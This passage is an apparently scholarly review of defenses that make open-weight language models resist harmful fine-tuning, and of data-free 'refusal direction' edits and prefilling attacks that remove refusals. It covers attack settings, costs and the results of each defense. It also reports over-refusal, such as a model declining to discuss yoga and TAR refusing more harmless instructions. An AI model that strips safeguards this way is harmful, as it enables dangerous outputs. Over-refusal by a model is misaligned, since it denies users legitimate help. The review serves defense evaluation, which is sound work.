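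Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested both RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models that the designers had released and, at first, the designers' own software and attacks. Their main change was to randomly reshuffle the training data for each of five runs. In some settings, the worst run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, two of which had supposedly failed completely and one partly. For each attack, the best of five runs raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, not far below that of the original Llama 3 model.

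An attacker can easily run the same program five times and keep the best result. A widely used training program also broke both defenses more reliably than the custom programs their designers had written.

Qi and colleagues then investigated why TAR had seemed to work. In some attacks, the gradients were very large in the first few steps, and the resulting updates probably broke the model before it could learn anything. When the researchers kept the early steps small, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the biology score every time. Training on harmless text also restored much of that score, and 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Harmless examples could not have taught either model the missing information, so the defenses had made it harder to reach without deleting it.

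The original tests missed other problems because of how they measured and averaged success. The first released TAR model appeared to be guessing on the biology questions, but it scored above 45% when researchers put the same questions in a chat format and read the whole reply. An updated version no longer had this flaw, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The headline result was an average over 28 attacks, most of which were variations on one method with one dataset. LoRA, a common technique that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights, largely defeated TAR even in its designers' tests. Only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so it barely affected the average, even though a real attacker would choose it.

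Qi and colleagues compare testing a defense to certifying a safe. One standard rating means only that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They would like designers of model defenses to be as specific about the attacks they have tested against.

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in response. They had found some dangerous material in training data that was meant to be harmless, which explained the chat-format flaw. A bug in a standard software library had also made the test attacks reuse data orders from the simulated attacks, so the model had in effect already been trained against them. After correcting both problems, they reported that TAR held up consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks but became unpredictable by 1,000. They now claimed resistance to hundreds of steps. Their revised results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are averages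 over up to 26 attacks. Guessing on these four-option questions gives a score of 25%.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-knowledge questions, undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| The same questions, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| The same questions, TAR after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The same questions, best other method after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
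| General knowledge, undefended model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

Averages like these still have the weakness that Qi and colleagues pointed out, but the gap between TAR and the other methods is large. TAR also causes a large loss of general knowledge, averaging 10.6 points before any attack. The developer can reduce this loss by giving tamper resistance less weight (a smaller λ_TR) in the objective. In the biology experiment, this raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised accuracy on the dangerous questions after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

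The defended model could still learn a harmless subject. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely affected the safeguard. But when the safeguard held against an attack, the model's general abilities collapsed. An honest user whose data happened to include restricted material could therefore end up with a broken model.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal, the safeguard that data-free edits remove. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered 63.9% of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. The TAR model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Qi and colleagues did not retest this version, and described the reported benefit as marginal.

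### Tests of SEAM

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B. They trained the defense with 4,000 harmful pairs, 4,000 refusals written by GPT-4o and 4,000 harmless pairs, then attacked the model with 1,000 other harmful pairs, varying the size of the training steps tenfold. The model stayed safe when the steps were small, but the largest steps reduced its average score on general tests from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them. Before the attack, the defense had lowered that average by less than a percentage point.

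The researchers count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% while the average general score stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions. They also mixed harmful pairs into harmless training data, as a user of a fine-tuning service might. With 20% harmful pairs, the defended model kept its general abilities and had a harmfulness score of 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

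The results were less clear when the researchers trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the other seven. In the weakest attack, harmfulness reached 11.7% while the general score stayed at 49.7%, which would narrowly count as a successful attack by their own standard. The undefended model reached 27.1% in the same attack, and stronger attacks on SEAM failed. Still, the result shows that an attacker may do better with gentle training than with aggressive training, so a fair test has to search the settings in between.

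Outside evidence is less favorable. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data, with no defense and with each of five defenses, and measured how many harmful requests the models then answered. The undefended model answered 76.6%. TAR reduced this to 50.4%, while SEAM, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster left it between 56.8% and 75.8%. The comparison leaves out damage to the attacked model's general abilities, which SEAM is partly designed to cause. TAR and SEAM themselves also lowered general ability more than SEAM's designers had found. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 68.0% for the undefended model, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Kuo and colleagues trained their own defended models, and better settings might have reduced these losses.

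Wang and colleagues suggest testing attacks that pursue a harmful task while trying to preserve the model's abilities. They tried a few simple attacks of this kind but did not search broadly.

### TamperBench: a search for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because each research group tested its own defense in its own way. They cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last only several hundred.

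The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights the defenses' designers had released. The defenses included TAR and three methods that work on a model's activations (circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT).

The researchers attacked each model in nine ways, none of which was a data-free weight edit. Six attacks trained the model on harmful answers. Two of these used English data, one training all the weights and the other an adapter. One used French data, and three added jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get past refusals, to the training data. Two more attacks trained the model on harmless text from books, to imitate a user who damages the safeguards by accident. The ninth optimized the numerical vectors given to the model as input, without changing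 the weights.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. The researchers did not search settings for the input-vector attack because each run took too much compute. They then discarded attacked models that exceeded their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy and, from the rest, kept the one with the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

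All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. One of the attacks with added jailbreaks was the most effective against 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored almost as high, at 0.82 with all the weights and 0.81 with an adapter, so adding jailbreaks helped little.

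Smaller models often had lower harmfulness scores, mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing; they refused about as often as larger models. Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After an attack, instruction-trained Qwen3 models were usually slightly less harmful than their base versions, and instruction-trained Llama 3 models were usually slightly more harmful. In a few trials, larger models were no more resistant. Adapter training on harmful answers raised the harmfulness score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

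Of the five released defenses, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 0.10. Part of the loss came from formatting, because the model often wrote out an option without its letter. When another language model graded the full responses, TAR's score rose to 0.24, still little more than half the undefended model's 0.45.

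The low score suggests that the attacked TAR model may have seemed safer partly because it was worse at answering anything. On average across the malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. A second version of the StrongREJECT grader showed a larger benefit, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR evidently preserved some refusals, but an attacker who searched the settings could still find one that removed most of them. Publishers would also have little reason to release a model that had lost so much of its ability, since few people would choose to download it.

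Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings each defense's designers recommended, with a few adjustments. TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Booster's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were within 0.04 of those for the undefended models.

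T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that protects selected layers, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to about 0.08, but attacks still raised their average harmfulness to at least 0.70. Its designers measured ability only after further fine-tuning on useful tasks, which may be why they did not report this drop.

The benchmark included SDD, a defense with a similar purpose to SEAM's, but not SEAM itself, RepNoise or the original Vaccine. SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that later harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. Hossain and colleagues saw this damage in small trials using 50 or 100 harmful examples. In the full search, though, SDD's average harmfulness on the instruction-trained Llama and Qwen3 was also within 0.04 of the undefended result, which means the search found settings that removed refusals and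 left most of the model's abilities intact. SEAM works differently and might do better, but it has not been tested with the same search.

### Tests with a weaker attacker

Some of these defenses were designed to resist weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a milder test. They limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. They tested two defenses, Booster and a simplified version of TAR whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64. For each defense, they searched for the settings that best resisted the strongest attack within those limits, then searched again for attacks on the newly defended models.

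The defenses did help here. With tuned settings, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it lowered the score of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also usually reduced the damage to the models' abilities, but the damage remained substantial. Booster still lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, compared with 0.14 before tuning. After the full-strength adapter attack, models trained with any version of either defense still had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

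The publisher of an open-weight model cannot limit attackers to 64 steps or 2% harmful data, but a company that sells fine-tuning can come much closer to enforcing such limits by capping the length of training and screening the data. Booster or a light form of TAR could then limit the damage from harmful examples that the screening misses.

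## Theory: why refusal can be removed without harmful answers

The data-free edit works because refusal depends largely on one direction in activation space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed this in 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters.

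### One direction that controls refusal

A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation vector. An activation can contain a large amount of a given direction, a small amount or none. Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions, including sentiment, humor and the language of a text.

Arditi and colleagues estimated the refusal direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They recorded the activations after the model had read each request but before it began to answer, so the method needs no harmful answers.

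A difference between two averages shows only that the direction correlates with harmful requests. To test whether refusal depended on it, the researchers removed the direction from the activations while the models processed 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused. The models refused less often and wrote unsafe answers. The researchers then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

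A weight edit can make the removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues estimated that this costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They also measured how the edit changed each model's scores on four standard tests. For the largest model in each family, the changes in percentage points were:

| | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (school science) | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) |
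|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only the TruthfulQA score fell consistently. The benchmark's questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so some drop is unsurprising.

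The direction did not account for all refusal in every model. After the edit, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of one set of test requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. Including the system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models. Whoever runs an open-weight model can leave the system prompt out, so it is not a safeguard for these models.

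Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and warn that it might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They are also unsure what the "refusal direction" represents. The name describes the effect of adding or removing the direction, but the direction may represent harm or danger.

### An example with two numbers

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference, (4, 0), lies entirely in the first number. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 3 and uses the second for something else, such as the subject of the request.

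A harmful request at (5, 2) then gets a refusal, and a harmless one at (1, 2) gets an answer. If someone sets the first coordinate to zero for every request, both become (0, 2). The later layers receive the same input for both requests, and since 0 is below 3, the model answers both. The second coordinate is unchanged, so the model still has the information it needs to write about the subject. Adding (4, 0) to the harmless request moves it to (5, 2) and triggers a refusal, as happened with the yoga question.

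Mathematicians call this kind of removal a projection. The two averages that reveal the coordinate contain nothing about how to answer a harmful request.

Harmful and harmless requests differ in more ways in a real model than in this example, so removing one direction leaves the other differences in place. Kuo and colleagues plotted the activations of an edited 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Before the model began to answer, the two groups were still clearly separate. As it wrote, the activations for the harmful requests it answered moved toward the harmless group. It refused every request whose activations stayed apart, but it also refused several whose activations had moved. The edit seems to have weakened the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, while leaving much of the recognition intact.

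### The gap in tamper-resistant training

Let θ be the weights that a developer releases, A(θ) the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and P(θ) the weights after a projection. TAR's objective covers θ and A(θ), and SEAM's only θ. Neither has a term for the model's behavior at P(θ). Kuo and colleagues write that standard defenses "place no constraint on the abliterated model".

The attacker computes a projection from activations, without using the gradient of any loss, and applies it to the weights in a single step. The projection therefore never triggers the damage that SEAM is designed to cause when an attacker follows the gradient.

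Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, make the gap easier to see, because they built a defense that slows training without changing what the model computes. They start from a standard result about gradient descent. In the worst case, the number of steps k that an attacker needs is at least

k ≥ (L · ‖θ_start − θ_goal‖)² ÷ ε²

where ‖θ_start − θ_goal‖ is the distance between the starting weights and the weights the attacker is looking for, ε is how close to zero the gradient must come, and L is a measure of how sharply the loss can curve. On a sharply curved loss, large steps overshoot, so the attacker has to take small ones. Doubling L quadruples the bound.

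Their method, SpecDef, raises L by greatly increasing how much some weight matrices stretch their inputs, then adds a layer that cancels the increase, so the model's outputs stay practically the same. The researchers applied it to a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose dangerous biology knowledge had been suppressed by another method, then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 10,000, the model broke down within about ten steps at all five step sizes they tried. A TAR model in the same experiment regained a score above 60% in about 66 steps at one of the larger step sizes. SpecDef changed accuracy on MMLU by less than a point, even with much larger multipliers.

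But if the added layer cancels the change exactly, the activations that reach the rest of the model are also the same as before. An attacker would measure the same refusal direction, and removing it would have the same effect. Rounding errors might complicate this in practice, but in principle a defense can make fine-tuning nearly impossible and still give no protection against a projection.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that their kind of defense has a limit even against training, because an attacker who understands it can add layers that spread out the stretching. If the largest stretch is a factor of a million, tripling the number of layers can reduce it to a hundred. This makes the model larger, but only in proportion to the number of layers. They conclude that stronger protection must come from something other than slowing down training.

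A tamper-resistant model may still withstand a projection even if its training objective leaves out P(θ), although the objective does not guarantee this. Training against simulated attacks changes the model's activations in many ways, and some of those changes may happen to make the refusal direction harder to find or less important. TAR, for example, partly resisted the edit in tests by Kuo and colleagues.

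The projection can also fail in principle, because a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without a difference between their averages. Suppose we change the two-number example so that the first number is 1 for every harmless request, −3 for half of the harmful requests, and 5 for the other half. The model refuses whenever this number is more than 3 away from 1, so it still separates the groups perfectly. But the harmful requests now also average 1, so an attacker who looks only at averages finds nothing to remove. This arrangement would not be secure, because a more careful attacker could still identify the first number by looking at how its values spread out.

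A defender cannot erase every difference between the two groups, because a model that could not distinguish harmful requests could not refuse them selectively. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *INSEP* when they explain why they reduce the separation along the refusal direction while training the model to keep refusing. Refusal then has to rely on some other structure that remains after the estimated direction is removed.

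### How many directions carry refusal

Later research has complicated the finding of a single refusal direction. The number of directions matters to a defender because protecting one helps little if an attacker can remove another.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but barely affected its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The search needed harmful answers as targets, but the researchers got these from the model itself by first removing the direction found from averages. The drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average with the optimized directions, so part of the damage from the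 simpler method seems to come from measuring the direction imprecisely.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, researchers found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal. Any combination of the directions in a set, with non-negative coefficients, also controlled refusal. These combinations form a cone, which contains infinitely many refusal directions. Directions from cones with more dimensions were less reliable, especially in small models. The larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions than the smaller ones did.

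Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one often weakened the other in later layers, because each layer mixes and transforms what it receives. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stayed equally strong when they removed the others. They found several, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the direction found from averages. All the searches used the same target answers, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

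Having several refusal mechanisms can help a defender, but only if each can produce a refusal when the others are gone. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes refusal with several directions as harder to remove, but the models in these experiments already had several, and removing one was often enough. A developer would probably have to train the directions to work independently. Tests also need an attacker who removes one direction, measures again and removes the next. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites this research as the reason for including such an attacker.

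### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as missing information or requests they cannot carry out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At a similarity of 0.5, removing one direction leaves 87% of the other's length.

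Whichever direction the researchers added, refusals of harmful and harmless requests nevertheless rose together, in most cases to close to 100%. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced warnings about illegality, while others made the model express confusion or point out that it was not human. To explain this, Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into smaller features. They found a small core that all the categories shared, and many other features that belonged to only one or a few.

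Removing directions produced larger differences. On a test covering all the categories, removing the direction for a single category turned between 14% and 39% of Llama 3's refusals into answers, and between 0% and 14% of Gemma 2's. Removing one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 69.5% of Llama 3's refusals into answers and 81.1% of Gemma 2's. The paper also reports that removing a direction based on safety requests eliminated most safety refusals. That is hard to reconcile with the test covering all the categories, where removing the same kind of direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma 2's refusals into answers, unless the test contained few safety requests. Removing the mixed direction worked much better than removing a single-category direction in all three models, but how poorly the single-category directions transfer is less certain.

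A defender who tests with one narrow set of harmful requests could therefore wrongly conclude that a model resists the edit, when it resists only an edit based on a badly estimated direction. Attackers can easily mix different kinds of requests, so the tests should too. Results should also separate safety refusals from other kinds, because a model that still declines incomplete questions may have lost its safety refusals.

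If adding any direction raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests equally, a developer cannot avoid over-refusal by choosing a better direction to strengthen. But Joad and colleagues compared directions based on averages or on the features they had identified. Wollschläger and colleagues found that with their optimized direction, the model refused more harmful requests at the same level of over-refusal, so choosing a better direction may help more than the 11 categories suggest.

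### Zero as a reference point

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, dispute a different part of the original account, which sets the coordinate to zero and so assumes that zero means "no refusal". This was nearly true in the two-number example, where harmless requests averaged 1. Suppose that harmless requests average 101, harmful ones average 105, and the model refuses above 103. Setting the coordinate to zero then moves it far below the values that later layers normally receive, and the model may produce nonsense. Setting it to 101, the harmless average, stops the refusals without this problem. An affine function has a fixed starting value, like the 101 here, instead of starting from zero.

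Marshall and colleagues found such a case in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back over the whole text. Plain removal made the model output strings of symbols and fragments. When they used the harmless average as the reference point, the model answered a harmful request coherently. In tests on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, their method generally controlled refusal more consistently than simply adding a direction.

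Given this result, a defended model that produces gibberish after a plain projection may only appear robust. The defense may just have moved the activations away from zero, and an attacker could correct for that by using the affine version of the projection. Brugere and colleagues include the affine version in their benchmark for this or a similar reason, and it would be useful for other evaluators to include it too.

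### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's judgment of whether a request is harmful is distinct from its decision to refuse. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the full prompt, which includes formatting markers added after the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. At the end of the full prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

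To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions played different roles, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", although it could make the model refuse the request itself. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness.

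Other researchers have found a similar separation but disagree about where in the model it occurs. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model and finds that in every layer the harm direction is nearly at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The two papers measure refusal differently, so the models may differ less than the results do.

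Refusal may also depend on only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped increasingly large parts of an OLMo model's moral representations between inputs. The effect on the model's moral judgments kept growing as the swapped part grew, but the effect on refusal leveled off after a single harm direction. This may help explain why the edit reduces capability so little, since removing a narrow signal leaves most of the model's moral understanding intact.

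One possible defense, used in *HARC*, is to connect refusal more firmly to the model's recognition of harm. An attacker might then have to damage that recognition to stop the refusals. This would be most useful if the model also needed the same recognition for ordinary work, because the attack would then weaken some of its abilities.

A monitor could also use the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, that reads the signal and does not depend on the model refusing. It correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for the Llama Guard 3 filter. A company that hosts models altered elsewhere could run such a monitor on its own machines.

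*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) is a broader and less encouraging evaluation. It tested 38 ways of reading the harm signal in 15 models and found no advantage over the model's own behavior at the same false-alarm rate. A host might therefore do just as well by watching an ordinary model for refusals. An edited model no longer refuses, so a monitor could still be useful there. The separate groups that Kuo and colleagues saw in their edited Llama suggest that the signal can survive a projection, but that was one small model, and a host would need to check larger ones before relying on the signal.

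## Experiments: fine-tuning defenses against data-free edits

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether defenses against fine-tuning also withstand a data-free edit. They protected models with SEAM or TAR, applied the edit, and counted the harmful requests the models then answered. SEAM barely helped. TAR helped more but made the model much less capable, and the paper contains conflicting figures for how well TAR resisted the edit.

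### Setup and main results

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has ordinary refusal training. Kuo and colleagues kept the original as the undefended model and trained one copy with SEAM and another with TAR, both on a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. TAR's designers had used the same data for their refusal version, but SEAM's designers had not.

The test requests came from three public datasets, BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. The judge was a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 and built for HarmBench. The researchers also tried prefilling, which, like the edit, needs no training. The attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

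| Test set | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Edit | Edit and prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
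| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

On AdvBench, none of the three models answered more than 5% of the requests before the edit. Afterwards, the undefended model answered 97%, the SEAM model 96% and the TAR model 62%. SEAM did a little better on BeaverTails, where it lowered the rate from 85% to 73%.

SEAM also failed at its main purpose, which is to ruin the model during an attack. After a single edit, the SEAM model's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, and its answers to harmless instructions became slightly more like the reference answers. This is expected from SEAM's formula, because the edit uses no gradient.

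Prefilling was much weaker than the edit. This result bears on the conclusion, in the abstract of the study's conference version, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, that these defenses "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". Researchers often use "shallow" for safety training that mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Prefilling supplies those words, so it tests for this weakness directly, but the 8-billion-parameter models still mostly refused. Their weakness seems to be that refusal depends heavily on something the edit can remove. However, the researchers used the same opening for every request, and a better-chosen one might have worked more often.

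The unedited TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests, four times as many as the undefended model, so on this test set TAR made the model less safe for ordinary users. The study's abstract gives success rates below 10% before the attacks, which is true of the other defended results in the table but not of this one.

### One edit or 96

The figures for the edit count an attack as successful if any of 96 variants succeeded. The variants differed in where and how strongly the researchers removed the refusal direction. The paper describes no similar search for the unedited models, so part of the increase may come from the extra tries.

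The judge's mistakes also add up over 96 tries, so a low error rate for single answers does not guarantee a low error rate for the final count. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of refusals as harmful, and those mistakes were independent, it would mark about 62% of requests as answered at least once even if the model had refused every time. The real effect would be smaller because variants of one model tend to respond alike.

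The researchers also measured what an attacker could do with fewer variants, chosen in advance for their success on separate validation requests. For comparison, the results below include the percentage answered before the edit.

| Test set | Defense | Before the edit | One variant | Five variants | Ten variants | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 58 | 69 | 70 | 73 |
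| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 84 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 30 | 47 | 52 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 8 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 40 | 56 | 61 | 77 |

These results confirm that SEAM offers little protection. One variant was enough to overcome it on two of the test sets. On HarmBench, the variant that did best in validation answered only 8% of the test requests, but five variants together answered 90%. The low figure is therefore probably due to an unlucky choice of variant.

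TAR looks much better when the attacker has only one edited model. On BeaverTails, the variant that did best in validation answered 6% of the requests, compared with 5% before the edit. The total share answered then rose slowly as the researchers added variants, so different variants were answering different requests. TAR would therefore be a more serious obstacle to someone who wants to publish a single model without refusals.

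Kuo and colleagues report that ten preselected variants recovered 85% of the full success rate on average, with a range of 96% to 100% for SEAM and 58% to 79% for TAR. Kuo and colleagues do not give single-variant results for the undefended model, so TAR's effect against a single edit cannot be calculated exactly. Arditi and colleagues' experiments suggest that this effect is large, because their single edits removed most refusals from many undefended chat models.

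### The conflicting figures for TAR

The two tables above give different rates for TAR with all 96 variants. On AdvBench, the rate is 62% in the main results and 68% in the results for smaller budgets. On HarmBench, the rates are 33% and 77%. The paper describes both sets of results as coming from the same search, and the SEAM figures match exactly.

The 33% cannot be right if the HarmBench results for smaller budgets are correct. One preselected variant answered 40% of the requests, and adding another 95 variants cannot lower the total. A mix-up between two copies of the TAR model might explain the difference, but the BeaverTails figure is 26% in both places. The paper and its appendices don't explain the discrepancy. The 77% seems safer because it is consistent with the other results in its table. If it is right, TAR lowered the edit's success on HarmBench from 97% to 77%, a much smaller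 reduction than the 33% figure implies.

The paper also gives conflicting rates for TAR on BeaverTails after the edit, first 26% and then 83% in a later experiment designed mainly to test ART, the researchers' own defense. A likely reason is that the later experiment used a different judge, BeaverDam-7B, and a held-out part of BeaverTails, both described in an appendix. The researchers do not discuss how these changes affected TAR's result, but the other models' rates rose too, from 85% to 99% for the undefended model and from 73% to 98% for SEAM.

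A judge that was more lenient toward all three models, or an easier set of requests, could account for most of the change, including TAR's increase of 57 percentage points. Rates near 100% have little room to rise, so it is fairer to compare the odds, meaning the number of requests answered for each one refused. The odds rose about 17-fold for the undefended model, 18-fold for SEAM and 14-fold for TAR. These odds are rough, since a single request makes a large difference near 99%. To be sure, both judges would have to score the same answers.

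The results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama have smaller discrepancies. The rate for SEAM after the full search on BeaverTails is 38%, 43% or 23%, depending on the table, and the rate for TAR is 16% or 10%. The paper doesn't explain these either, and it reports no repeated training runs that would show how much the results normally vary. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two defenses may therefore mean very little. Such variation is much too small to explain SEAM's failure at 8 billion parameters.

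### RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster

The experiment with the BeaverDam judge also covered three other defenses. Kuo and colleagues compared the edit with a fairly mild fine-tuning attack, which trained the models for 20 epochs on 900 harmless movie reviews and only 100 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of BeaverTails requests that each model answered after each attack.

| Defense | After fine-tuning | After the edit |
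|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| Booster | 71.8 | Not reported |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |

The researchers write that all five defenses remained vulnerable to the edit, but their table has no figure for Booster. In all the other rows, the edit was more successful than fine-tuning. The comparison probably favors the edit, because the paper describes only one setting for the fine-tuning attack and doesn't mention any change from its usual practice of counting the edit's successes over 96 variants.

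Vaccine lowered the success of both fine-tuning and the edit by about 20 points. RepNoise had almost no effect on fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for, but lowered the edit's success by 12 points. It may have done so by scrambling the activations that the edit uses to find the refusal direction. It may also have made the model worse at answering questions of any kind. The paper reports no capability scores for the RepNoise, Vaccine or Booster models, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

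### TAR's lower capability

Before the edit, the TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, down from 68.0%, which is a loss of nearly half of its advantage over guessing. It also refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, up from 0.1%.

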